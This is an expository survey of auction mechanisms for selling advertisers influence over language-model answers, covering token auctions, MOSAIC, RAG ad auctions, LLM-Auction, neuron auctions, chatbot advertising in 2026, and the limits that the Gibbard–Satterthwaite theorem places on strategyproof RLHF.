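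Liu and colleagues tested LAMA in simulations of questions about workouts, vacations and cars, with three advertisers for each topic and values predicted by a model. LAMA earned 0.83 per query, compared with 0.75 for an auction that generates each advertiser's preferred answer and then sells the placement at the second-highest price. Welfare differed much less, at 0.52 against 0.51. Advertisers can't realistically calculate the reports that LAMA needs, so the platform's model makes them on their behalf, which means advertisers must trust estimates made by the company that bills them.

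### Longer texts cost more

Soumalias and colleagues also object that spending grows with the length of the text. If every token were as contested as in the worked example, participant 1 would pay about 26 for 100 tokens and 52 for 200, even if the longer advert brought in no more customers.

Uncontested tokens are free, so real bills would grow more slowly than this. Participants can also lower their bids. With linear mixing, if everyone divides their bids by ten, the mix stays the same and all payments fall to a tenth. But to choose the right bid per token, a participant has to know roughly how long the text will be and how much of it others will contest. The auctioneer also has an incentive to favour wordy adverts, because they bring in more money. Fixing the length in advance would help with both problems.

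LAMA avoids this difficulty because its intermediate charges cancel out. An advertiser's total bill depends on its final position and everyone's initial reports, not on the number of tokens generated in between.

### Whether participants would submit honest models

The token auction treats participants' models as public knowledge, and lets them choose only their bids. Soumalias and colleagues point out that it is easy to manipulate without this assumption. In the worked example, suppose participant 1 submits a model that always writes A, although it really wants A only 80% of the time:

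| Participant 1's model | Bid | Probability of A | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8, 0.2) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Exaggerated (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The bidder gets exactly the same mix for 40% less. Exaggerating helps a bidder whenever a rule averages reports, and this payment rule doesn't remove the gain because it measures the effect of the bid and treats the model as fixed.

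Dütting and colleagues defend the assumption on two grounds. First, they assume that the auctioneer can query the models directly. Second, they consider it implausible that an advertiser could usefully distort its next-token distributions, because language models are opaque and it is hard to foresee how changing a probability will affect the finished text. In their view, a model distils its owner's complicated preferences over whole texts into a form that the owner couldn't easily improve on.

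This argument works against precise manipulation of individual tokens, but a participant can exaggerate crudely without understanding the model. In the demonstrations, each participant's model was only a prompt, so an advertiser could add "mention the brand in every sentence" and compare the resulting adverts. Access to the model doesn't help the auctioneer much either, since it shows only what the participant submitted, which may differ from what the participant wants.

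An auctioneer can limit exaggeration by writing the prompts itself and letting each participant fill in only a name and a product, as Dütting and colleagues did. Participants then have little to misreport apart from their bids, but they lose most of the freedom that submitting a model was supposed to give them to express their preferences.

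## Auctioning influence over whole answers

In a token auction, the auctioneer accepts each advertiser's language model without verifying it, and an advertiser may pay for the start of a sentence that a rival then finishes. Soumalias and colleagues address both problems with MOSAIC, an auction over complete answers. Advertisers score finished texts, and the payment rule accounts for the possibility that any score is false.

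### Generate, score and draw

The platform has the same objective as a provider that fine-tunes a shared model: the highest total reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. An optimally tuned model would give each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$. No platform can train such a model for every query, so MOSAIC chooses among a limited number of finished answers:

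1. A generating model writes $M$ candidate answers to the user's query.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for every candidate, and the platform adds these up.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random, with probabilities

$$P(y_j)=\frac{a_j\exp(R(y_j)/\beta)}{\sum_k a_k\exp(R(y_k)/\beta)},\qquad a_j=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}$$

The factor $a_j$ corrects for how often the generating model writes each answer. Suppose a query has only two possible answers, and one of them names a brand. The reference model writes the branded answer 0.1% of the time, the advertisers' total reward for it is 7, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimally tuned model would write it 52% of the time. But if the reference model generates 20 candidates, the chance that any of them names the brand is only 2%.

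Now suppose the generating model is instructed to mention the brand and does so half the time. About ten of the 20 candidates are then branded. Each of these has a factor of 0.002, compared with about 2 for each of the others, and the draw selects a branded answer with the correct probability of about 52%.

The same cancellation explains why MOSAIC converges to the optimally tuned model. As $M$ grows, each answer's share of the candidates approaches its probability under the generating model. Multiplying by $a_j$ replaces that probability with the reference probability. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, provided that the generating model can produce every answer the reference model can. MOSAIC doesn't require retraining or access to anyone's weights, because the models only have to write answers and compute the probabilities of existing ones.

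Advertisers can submit language models instead of scores. The platform then scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the advertiser's model to its probability under the reference model. This score reflects which answers the advertiser prefers but not how much money the preference is worth, so the advertiser also has to supply a scale, which works much like a bid. The logarithms add up over an answer's tokens, so bills may still grow with length, which is one of the faults Soumalias and colleagues find in token auctions.

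### Why honesty pays even with few candidates

VCG payments can fail when a platform only approximates the best outcome. MOSAIC approximates only in its set of candidates, which the reported rewards can't affect. The formula above then finds the exact optimum among all lotteries over those candidates. MOSAIC thus follows Nisan and Ronen's principle of restricting the outcomes in advance and then optimising exactly among them.

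The underlying result predates language-model auctions and comes from *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012). They studied rules that choose an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its total value, and wanted the randomness to hide each participant's values from anyone who sees the outcome. They showed that such a rule exactly maximises social welfare plus a multiple of entropy, a measure of how random the choice is, so suitable payments make honesty a dominant strategy. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains these payments as the VCG payments for an auction with one extra player who cares only about entropy. In MOSAIC, the reference model takes that player's place.

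Write $S$ for the sum in the denominator of the drawing rule and $S_{-i}$ for the same sum without bidder $i$'s rewards. The bidder pays its expected reported reward minus a logarithm:

$$p_i=\sum_j P(y_j)\,r_i(y_j)-\beta\log\frac{S}{S_{-i}}$$

An honest bidder's net gain is therefore $\beta\log(S/S_{-i})$, and no false report can beat it. As a function of the bidder's reported rewards, $\beta\log S$ has slope $P(y_j)$ with respect to the reward for candidate $j$. It is also convex, so it never falls below any of its tangents. Apart from a constant, an honest bidder's gain is the value of this function at the bidder's true rewards. A false report replaces the function with its tangent at that report, still evaluated at the true rewards, so the gain can't be higher. Soumalias and colleagues put this in terms of cyclic monotonicity, the general condition for truthful payments.

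Their payment equals what the extended VCG payment for fine-tuning would be if the candidates were the only possible answers. They present it as an alternative to VCG, which they reject because nobody can find the exact optimum over all possible answers.

### A worked auction

Suppose there are three candidates with equal factors $a_j$, and $\beta$ is 1. Bidder 1's rewards for them are (2, 0, 0) and bidder 2's are (0, 1, 0). The totals are 2, 1 and 0, so the odds are proportional to $e^2$, $e$ and 1. The table shows how bidder 1 fares with different reports, with figures rounded:

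| Bidder 1's report | Odds of the three answers | True value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), honest | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.330 | 0.474 | 0.856 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.845 | 0.112 | 0.733 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 1.872 | 1.231 | 0.642 |
| (2, −2, 0) | 0.844, 0.042, 0.114 | 1.688 | 0.985 | 0.702 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.424 |

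If bidder 1 doubles its claim, its favourite answer becomes almost certain, but its payment rises by more than the value it gains. Pretending to dislike the rival's answer also adds more to its payment than to its value. When bidder 1 reports honestly, it pays 0.474, of which 0.331 covers the reward that bidder 2 loses and 0.143 covers the extra KL penalty. Bidder 2 pays 0.077 and nets 0.168.

A lone bidder also pays, because it still competes with the reference model. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would pay 0.433, whereas a token auction with linear mixing would charge it nothing.

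Bidder 1 owes 0.474 whichever answer the draw produces, so about a third of the time it pays for an answer that is worth nothing to it. The platform could instead charge 0.713 when the first answer appears and nothing otherwise. The average payment would be the same, and bidder 1 would never pay more than the answer is worth to it.

### What the offset adds

MOSAIC also charges each bidder $\beta\log S_{-i}$, which Soumalias and colleagues call the offset. Truthful reporting remains optimal because the offset doesn't depend on the bidder's own report.

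Without the offset, every honest bidder would get the same net gain, $\beta\log S$, which is 2.41 in the example if every $a_j$ is 1. The platform would owe 1.08 to bidder 1 and 2.16 to bidder 2, who contributes less. It would also owe 2.41 to any irrelevant advertiser that joined with zero reward for every answer, such as a VPN company when the user asks about music lessons. Such companies would have a reason to join, and mentioning them would make the candidate answers worse for everyone else. With the offset, the VPN company pays nothing and gains nothing, and each bidder's net gain equals what its presence adds to the platform's objective.

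### Taking part when one answer affects everyone

A firm that stays out of this auction can still lose, unlike in an ordinary auction, because the user receives a single answer and that answer may promote a rival. Rewards can also be negative. If the platform calculates them from language models, an advertiser's reward is negative for every answer to which its own model gives a lower probability than the reference model does.

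Suppose a third bidder with rewards (−1, −1, 0) joins the example. If it reports honestly, the probabilities of the three answers become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and it pays 0.068. Its expected reward minus the payment is −0.856, which is still negative but better than the −0.910 it would get by staying out.

No payment rule can raise every such bidder's payoff to at least zero while keeping both MOSAIC's probabilities of choosing each answer and bidders' incentive to report honestly. The harm has no upper limit, so a subsidy that always covered it would have to be infinite or depend on how much harm the bidder reports. In the second case, bidders would exaggerate the harm.

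Soumalias and colleagues therefore call MOSAIC "almost" individually rational. An advertiser with zero reward for every candidate gets exactly zero. One whose rewards are all zero or more doesn't lose on average over the draw, whatever the others report, but could still lose on a particular answer.

As with the payments for fine-tuning, an honest bidder does at least as well as it would by staying out, because reporting all zeros costs nothing and has the same effect as staying out. This holds only if the candidate answers are the same whether or not the bidder takes part. In practice they may differ, because a platform that knows who is bidding can prompt the generating model to mention those firms.

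### The experiments and their limits

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 user queries with two fictitious advertisers each, running every query with 25 random seeds for a total of 1,250 runs. They used Llama-2 7B as the reference model and simulated each advertiser's own model by instructing Llama-2 7B to advertise that company. In the baseline version, the reference model wrote the candidate answers. In the context-aware version, the generating model also received a short description of each advertiser and an instruction to try to mention both.

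Context made a large difference. For a question about learning an instrument online, the context-aware answer recommended both MusicMastery's lessons and InstaTune's learning tools, while the baseline answer named neither. Four context-aware candidates did better than 20 baseline ones, measured by how probable the returned answers would be under the optimally tuned model. With 20 candidates, the context-aware version came close to the level estimated for the optimal model. Extra baseline candidates didn't raise the advertisers' rewards.

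That estimate is indirect because drawing answers from the optimal model would have required training one for each query. The researchers instead used the probability that the reference model gives its own answers as a stand-in. Reaching this level shows that the returned answers are about as probable as they should be, but not that each appears with the right frequency. Separate runs with five and ten advertisers also needed about 20 candidates.

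The offset worked as intended, raising the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its net gain from 0.4 to 0.8. On average, advertisers gained from taking part in the context-aware version but not in the baseline version, where they had little to gain.

The context-aware version still leaves a gap in the incentives, because advertisers write their own descriptions and the proof of honesty covers only their reports on candidates that already exist. Suppose bidder 1's description leads the generating model to praise bidder 1 equally in all three candidates, so that its true rewards are (2, 2, 2). An honest report then leaves the odds unchanged, and bidder 1 gains 2 and pays nothing. Soumalias and colleagues say that descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, which limits this trick. A platform could also have the reference model write half the candidates and use the average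 of the two models' probabilities as $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, so that candidates praising the brand would compete with candidates that don't mention it.

How much computation MOSAIC needs depends on whether one counts model calls or time. With $n$ bidders, $M$ candidate answers and $L$ tokens per answer, MOSAIC needs $M(L+n+1)$ model calls and a token auction needs $Ln$. With ten bidders instead of two, the tenfold difference in the earlier comparison would shrink to about twofold, because each extra bidder in MOSAIC only has to score finished answers. Soumalias and colleagues measured time instead, and equate a MOSAIC query to five ordinary ones. A single graphics processor took 60.5 seconds to write 20 candidates and 12.0 seconds to write one. Platforms can calculate payments after showing the answer, so billing doesn't lengthen the user's wait.

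Llama-2 is old by current standards, and so is Flan-T5, the 2022 model used to repeat the experiment. This doesn't affect the honesty result, but current models that write long answers could need many more than 20 candidates. The factor $a_j$ is a product of one ratio per token, so it varies more in longer answers, and one or two candidates may then get nearly all the weight.

### Bidders who know something useful

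MOSAIC treats reports purely as preferences, but a bidder may also have information that could improve the answer for everyone. For example, a hotel chain's booking records may show what people who ask about Hawaii want. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies bidders who have both preferences and such information, and who can lie about either.

They prove that no payment rule based only on bidders' reports can always produce the best outcome and keep bidders honest. A standard VCG payment charges the hotel chain for what the others lose, but the platform has to estimate that loss partly from information the chain supplied. In their example, no payment rule can keep bidders honest about both their preferences and their information, because the two goals require incompatible payments.

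Their solution is to finish calculating payments after the user has reacted. The platform uses the bidders' reports to choose the answer, then uses clicks, follow-up questions or reading time to estimate what the user wanted. It calculates the other bidders' values from this estimate, so a bidder's claims about the user affect its payment only by influencing which answer is chosen.

Suppose bidders want to influence how much of an answer deals with cheap hotels, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each bidder loses the square of the distance between the answer and its own ideal. A hotel chain has a bias of 2, meaning that its ideal is 2 above the user's, and a rival has no bias. The estimate of what the user wants is 5 based on the rival's data alone and 8 when the chain's data are added. The best answer is 9, the estimate of 8 plus the bidders' average bias of 1. If feedback eventually reveals what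 the user wanted, the chain can expect to receive $(8-5)^2=9$ for its information and pay $2^2/4=1$ for its bias. If its data had moved the estimate by only 0.5, it could have expected to receive 0.25 and still pay 1.

The same approach works with a KL penalty, which makes a bidder also pay for moving the answer away from the reference model. The reference model can use the bidders' information.

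Honest reporting is a posterior equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. If all the other bidders report honestly, a bidder who also does so would not regret it after learning their reports. But if one bidder falsifies its data, honesty may stop being the best response for the rest. The guarantee is exact if feedback reveals the truth, or if the feedback is right on average and rewards depend linearly on what the user wants. Otherwise a bidder may gain a little by lying, though this gain shrinks as feedback accumulates.

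Bergemann and colleagues' theoretical analysis of ordinary click auctions shows how feedback can mislead. Suppose firm 1 values a click at 10 and gets one from 1% of users, while firm 2 values a click at 5 and gets one from 4%. Showing firm 2's advert is worth twice as much per user. If the winner pays the rival's value for each click, firm 1 can win by claiming an enormous click rate, then pay 5 per click and gain an average of 0.05 per user. A proper payment would depend on how often users would have clicked on firm 2's advert, but they never saw it, so the platform needs estimates from other auctions.

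### Cutting the cost of generation

A platform can save far more by not holding an auction for each query. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) has the platform choose one setting per hour or day and use it for every answer in that period. The setting gives each advertiser a strength level, which the prompt turns into an instruction about how prominently to feature that advertiser. The mechanism, IAMFM, searches for the setting with the highest total value for the advertisers and the user.

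IAMFM saves tokens in this search by judging unfinished answers. It tries many settings on simulated users, generates only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and has a judge model predict the value of the complete answer. It then tests promising settings on openings of 60 and 120 tokens, and on full answers of 240. One version drops the weakest settings at each stage. Another fits a statistical model to all the results, so each test also gives information about similar settings.

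Each advertiser then pays a VCG charge. To calculate it, the platform needs to find the best setting with that advertiser's strength at zero. Reusing the statistical model from the main search gave a result within 0.2 points of welfare without generating more text, while a fresh search needed 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to get within about 1 point. As with undertrained models, the most an advertiser can gain by lying is the gap between the welfare the main search achieves and the best possible welfare.

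This bound requires that the welfare figure for the setting without an advertiser not depend on that advertiser's report. The proof counts only the others' values, so it satisfies this, but the payment formula in the main text also includes the advertiser's own value. An advertiser could therefore lower its bill by understating how much it likes answers that barely feature it. Under the same formula, an honest advertiser nets only the increase in total welfare that its presence brings, which may be less than it would get for free by staying out. In the tests, a burger restaurant's value was about 52 at the best setting and still 45 when it had the lowest strength and its rival the highest. Leaving the advertiser's own value out of the comparison, as the proof does, fixes both problems. But reusing the search data still leaves some dependence, since each advertiser's reports influence which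 settings the search explores.

The tests simulated a food court with the burger restaurant, a Thai restaurant, five types of customer and 25 possible settings. With search budgets of at least 32,000 tokens, the version with the statistical model reached an average welfare of 190.7, compared with 187.0 and 185.9 for two methods that tested only full answers. This 2 to 3% gain depends on scores from GPT-4o-mini, an older small model that acted as judge. In one example, an opening that recommended only the burger restaurant to a hurried customer scored 80 for that restaurant and 106 for its Thai rival. Predicted total welfare for this answer fell from 229 at 30 tokens to 147 at 120, and the finished text scored 203.

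A search of 64,000 tokens uses about as much text as MOSAIC would generate for 13 queries of this length, so IAMFM needs much less computation on a busy platform. However, it does not adjust to each query. The hurried customer and the one looking for spicy food get answers written with the same two strength levels, even if one restaurant has nothing to offer them.

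## Protecting the user when others bid on the answer

A chatbot's user doesn't bid in the auction, so designers usually represent the user's interests through either a term in the objective or a limit on what advertisers can buy. How well this protects the user depends on what the term or limit measures and how much weight the platform gives it.

### Closeness to a reference model

In MOSAIC, the KL penalty stands in for the user's interests. Suppose the reference model recommends each of two lenders half the time. The penalty for always naming the first is $\beta\ln 2\approx0.69\beta$, whether the two lenders are equally good or the first charges twice the interest. If the reference model names a lender only 1% of the time, the penalty for always naming it is about $4.6\beta$. The penalty therefore discourages recommendations that the reference model rarely makes, but an advertiser with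 enough money can still buy them.

The platform can also enter its own bidder. In *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*, advertisers bid on the content of a shared image, and a dummy bidder represents the platform's requirements with a caption such as "A person walking down a city street". The dummy's value counts towards welfare like any other bidder's. This makes the trade-off between the platform's requirements and the advertisers' interests explicit, but the platform writes the caption and sets its value.

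### Making adverts compete with ordinary text

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction for prominence within a paragraph that summarises several adverts. A platform could show this paragraph beside an answer without changing the answer. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting adverts into the answer. The answer is divided into segments, such as sentences, and the model writes each one using the advert that wins the auction for that segment as a source. This requires no extra generation, but only adverts compete, so every segment has to promote something, even when no advert is a good match.

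*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* lets organic text, a factual summary without adverts, compete for each segment too:

1. The platform scores the relevance $q_i$ of each advert and the relevance $q_0$ of the organic text.
2. It sets a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept, of $f(q_0)/q_i$ for each advert. Here $f(q_0)$ is the value it assigns to organic text.
3. It removes adverts that bid below their reserve and draws one of the remaining sources with probability

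$$x_i=\frac{\tilde q_i\exp(s_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\tilde q_j\exp(s_j/\lambda)}$$

The $\tilde q_i$ are the relevance scores of the remaining sources, rescaled to add up to 1. For an advert, $s_i$ is $\tilde q_i$ times the advertiser's bid, and for organic text, $s_i$ is the platform's value on the same scale. An advertiser pays only if the user clicks.

The main test asked what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. Organic text had a relevance of 0.80 and $f(q_0)=2q_0^{0.8}$, which gives it a value of 1.67. The reserves follow from the reported scores:

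| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Reserve | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing (flights) | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| TropicStay (lodging) | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| WanderBite (dining) | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |

With $\lambda=1$, the first sentence draws on organic text 35% of the time, TropicStay 35% and SunWing 30%. But an advertiser can still get an irrelevant advert past the reserve by bidding enough. If NovaSkin bid 3.50, it would qualify and win the first sentence 18% of the time. If the platform halved the value it assigns to organic text, four of the five adverts would qualify at their current bids.

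Honest bidding is exactly optimal within each segment if relevance is proportional to click rates. The proof doesn't cover the whole answer. In the version where each advertiser can win only once, an advertiser might gain by losing the first segment and facing a weaker rival for the second.

Another version holds a single auction for the whole answer and charges VCG payments. Its proof doesn't account for the effect of an advertiser's own bid on whether it passes the reserve. This version uses a lower value for organic text, which reduces WanderBite's reserve to 2.06. Suppose WanderBite values a click at 2 and the adverts don't affect each other's relevance. An honest bid of 2 would exclude it, but a bid of 2.10 gets it in, and its VCG payment is zero because it displaces nobody. Charging at least the reserve would remove the gain from overbidding.

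The paper emphasises revenue per advert, which favours auctions that show fewer adverts. Multiplying by the number of adverts gives approximate revenue per answer:

| Version | Auction | Adverts per answer | Revenue per advert | Revenue per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers can win repeatedly | Quality-preserving | 2.15 | 1.64 | 3.5 |
| | Adverts only | 3.00 | 1.13 | 3.4 |
| Each advertiser wins at most once | Quality-preserving | 1.67 | 1.63 | 2.7 |
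| | Adverts only | 3.00 | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| One auction for the whole answer | Quality-preserving | 2.00 | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| | Adverts only | 3.00 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

Letting organic text compete reduced revenue by about 14% and 19% in two of the three comparisons. But it also brought the answers closer in meaning to advert-free answers, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

### Training a model to balance bids and users

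*LLM-Auction*, by researchers at Alibaba, makes the language model itself the allocation rule. The model's prompt contains the question, a user profile and every candidate advert with its bid. In each round of training, the platform collects clicks on the model's answers and uses them to fit a click predictor. It then samples five new answers per question and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. The score of an answer $y$ is

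$$R(y)=\sum_i b_i\,\hat f_i(y)-10N(y)^2-500\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{format error}\}$$

where $b_i$ is advertiser $i$'s bid, $\hat f_i$ is the predicted chance of a click on its advert, and $N$ is the number of adverts. The user's interest enters the score only through the number of adverts and their formatting. The first advert costs 10 points, the second another 30 and the third another 50. Bids range from 1 to 100, so an advert with a bid of 90 and a 50% chance of a click adds 45 points, enough to justify a second advert but not a third. A false claim costs nothing unless it makes a click less likely.

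Training also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, whereas the theory penalizes moving away from the original model. If every round used the same scores and reached the exact optimum, six rounds would have the same effect as a single round with one-sixth of the penalty. The model can therefore move much further from the original than the size of the penalty suggests.

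Advertisers pay their own bid for each click, because exact payments would take too much computation. Those who want to maximise profit then do best to bid below their true value $v_i$:

$$b_i=v_i-\beta\,\frac{A_i}{V_i}$$

$A_i$ is the advertiser's expected click rate, and $V_i$ measures how much that rate varies between possible answers. Suppose an advert gets a click 80% of the time when it appears, and $\beta$ is 2. If the advert appears in half of all answers, the advertiser should bid 5 below its value. If the advert appears in 90% of answers, the advertiser should bid 25 below its value, because a higher bid can gain little more exposure. Honest bidding is optimal only for advertisers that maximize value while earning a required return on spending, and only if training finds the optimal model. "Honest" here means bidding the value divided by the required return.

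Simulations with 3,000 test questions produced these results:

| Method | Revenue per question | Adverts per answer | Clicks per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before auction training | 70 | 4.42 | 44% |
| Segment auction with adverts only | 82 | 2.98 | 44% |
| MOSAIC | 107 | 3.33 | 55% |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 2.44 | 76% |

Every method in this comparison charged advertisers their own bids, and the bids stayed fixed. The revenue figures therefore show how well each method matched adverts to high bids and likely clicks, not what advertisers would pay if they bid strategically.

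The clicks came from Qwen3-4B, a small language model that simulated users. Across 703 adverts, its decisions matched the majority of three professional annotators 75% of the time, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Like the model, the annotators judged what a described user would click, so the check included no users with questions of their own.

### Selling activity inside the network

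In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose selling advertisers influence over a model's internal activity. They use fill-in-the-blank sentences to find the neurons, or units within the network, that most increase the probability of a brand's name. They rank these neurons by their effect on the brand minus their effect on rival brands. An advertiser buys $k$ neurons, and while the model writes, the platform doubles the activity of the brand's top $k$ neurons and rescales the layer to keep its overall magnitude unchanged. Multiplying their activity by 1.5 or less had little effect, while tripling it often made the model repeat brand names.

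The platform offers each advertiser a menu of neuron counts and prices. A neural network sets the prices from the other advertisers' bids, and the advertiser receives the option with the highest value minus price. Since an advertiser's bid doesn't affect its own prices, bidding honestly gets it the best option on the menu.

This guarantee is exact only if rivals' purchases don't affect the advertiser's clicks. In tests with 100 pairs of brands, a brand's own neurons mattered most, but the brands still affected each other somewhat. An advertiser's bid also influences its rivals' prices, so it might gain by misreporting if that led them to buy fewer neurons.

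The mechanism protects the user through its prices and has no separate cap on $k$ beyond the largest option on the menu. The platform trains the price network to maximise revenue plus a weight times answer quality, which is the average of a language model's scores for relevance and coherence. In one example, a user has seen news of a humanitarian crisis and asks where to donate:

| Neurons bought for the Red Cross | Price | Effect on the answer |
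|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A brief mention |
| 200 | 0.372 | More detail, including a link to its website |
| 700 | 0.419 | The Red Cross appears much earlier |

The first 200 neurons cost 0.372, but the next 500 add only 0.047, so the price does little to discourage the most aggressive option. Raising the weight on quality improved quality and reduced revenue. In one of two cases, revenue fell to zero because the answers with the highest click scores were far from the best ones for users. In the other, revenue stayed high even when quality was high.

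### What quality scores miss

An answer can score well on relevance and coherence and still lead the user to a worse choice. Similarity scores have the same weakness, because replacing one hotel with a more expensive one nearby barely changes an answer's overall meaning. In a sample from the quality-preserving auction, the model describes certain villas as "available exclusively through TropicStay". A reader may take this for a fact about where to stay in Hawaii, and neither the reserve price nor the similarity score measures whether it is true.

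Clicks can also be a misleading measure of whether an ad helps the user. For a question about nourishing soups for elderly people and children, the model advertised a sofa before auction training and a vitamin B12 supplement after it. *LLM-Auction* counts this as better matching, and the supplement is certainly closer to the question. But users are also more likely to mistake a relevant health product for advice, and the score doesn't measure whether the family needs it.

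These systems may reward adverts that are hard to recognise. The prompt in the quality-preserving auction instructs the model to connect the answer and the advert "very naturally". *LLM-Auction* instructs its simulated user to favour adverts that blend in, so training on that user's clicks teaches the model to write such adverts. *LLM-Auction* marks the advert's title, but not the surrounding sentences that promote the product.

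In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 179 people to chatbots with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Participants struggled to notice the adverts and rated answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. A platform that relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore conclude that hiding adverts improves its answers.

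A better test would measure what people decide. A platform could give people a purchase to make, randomly show half of them sponsored answers, and compare the two groups' choices on price and suitability. It could also ask them to identify which parts of the answer were sponsored.

### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI's stated policy is to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced the first test on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the US on the Free and Go tiers, and promised that adverts would not influence answers. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company will not accept money to influence answers. Users can avoid adverts by paying for a higher tier or, on the Free tier, by accepting fewer daily messages.

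Advertisers buy labelled placements separate from the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries and finds possible adverts. A language model then nominates candidates. *LLM-Auction* also describes placing adverts outside the answer as current industry practice, citing Google, Microsoft and Perplexity.

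Separate placements simplify the auction, but they don't guarantee honest bidding. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a test in which several advertisers share one placement, sold by second-price auction. If each pays the next-highest bid, an advertiser may gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the top position gets 10 clicks and the second gets 8, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 9 and 4. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser pays 9 per click and gains 10 in total. If it bid 5 instead, it would get the second position at 4 per click and gain 48. VCG payments would remove this incentive to underbid.

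Separation also doesn't ensure that an advert is suitable. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that adverts appeared in conversations on unrelated subjects. OpenAI says that it screens out sensitive conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). However, the company changed its rules four times between March and August, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

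The promise that adverts do not affect ChatGPT's answers relies on OpenAI's own account. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the adverts, not whether they affect answers. Outsiders could test for an effect by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without adverts and comparing the recommendations. This would detect influence at the time of answering, but not a change to the model that serves both groups.

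The promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (16 September 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an advert opens a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The user chooses to start this conversation, but a sponsor with a stake in the user's decision pays for the agent advising them.

Consumer law mainly requires disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an advert as deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature in a way that matters to their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for higher search rankings. Both sets of rules predate auctions over chatbot answers, and neither requires an answer to be impartial if the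 platform clearly discloses the payment. Platforms can easily label a separate placement, but an auction over neurons is much harder to disclose because the payment can affect every sentence, leaving no particular passage to label.

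## Strategyproof training without payments and what it costs

When participants won't pay, a provider can change only how it combines their reports, and a theorem from the 1970s limits what that can achieve.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose voters can rank several options in any order, and a rule picks one winner without using chance. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always pick one fixed voter's favourite. With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win.

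Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance, requiring honesty to be best however strongly voters hold their preferences. Every strategyproof rule is then a lottery, with fixed odds, over rules where only one voter's ranking counts and rules where only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also pick an option whenever everyone ranks it first, only random dictatorship remains.

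### From training to voting

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by turning a vote into a training problem. They treat the $m$ possible answers to a single prompt as the options. Every answer has its own feature, so a rater's weights can put the answers in any order. A rater's favourite has a reward of 1, the second choice has $1-\epsilon$, and the $j$-th choice after that has $\epsilon(m-j)$, for a tiny $\epsilon$. So each rater likes two answers about equally and cares little about the rest.

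Any training method that picks one answer from such reports is also a voting rule. If no rater can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying under the rule. A strategyproof method must therefore either obey one fixed rater or choose between at most two answers. With five raters, four answers and $\epsilon=0.01$, obeying one rater can go badly wrong:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
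|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Each of raters 2 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 4.99 | 3.97 | 0.04 |

A method that obeys rater 1 picks A, for a total reward of 1, although B would give 4.99. A method that can only pick C or D does even worse if everyone likes A and B best, because no rater then gets more than 0.01. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the worst case for $k$ raters approaches

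$$\frac{\text{welfare under the strategyproof method}}{\text{highest possible welfare}}\le\frac1k$$

More data would not help, since the argument already gives the method perfect knowledge of the reported preferences.

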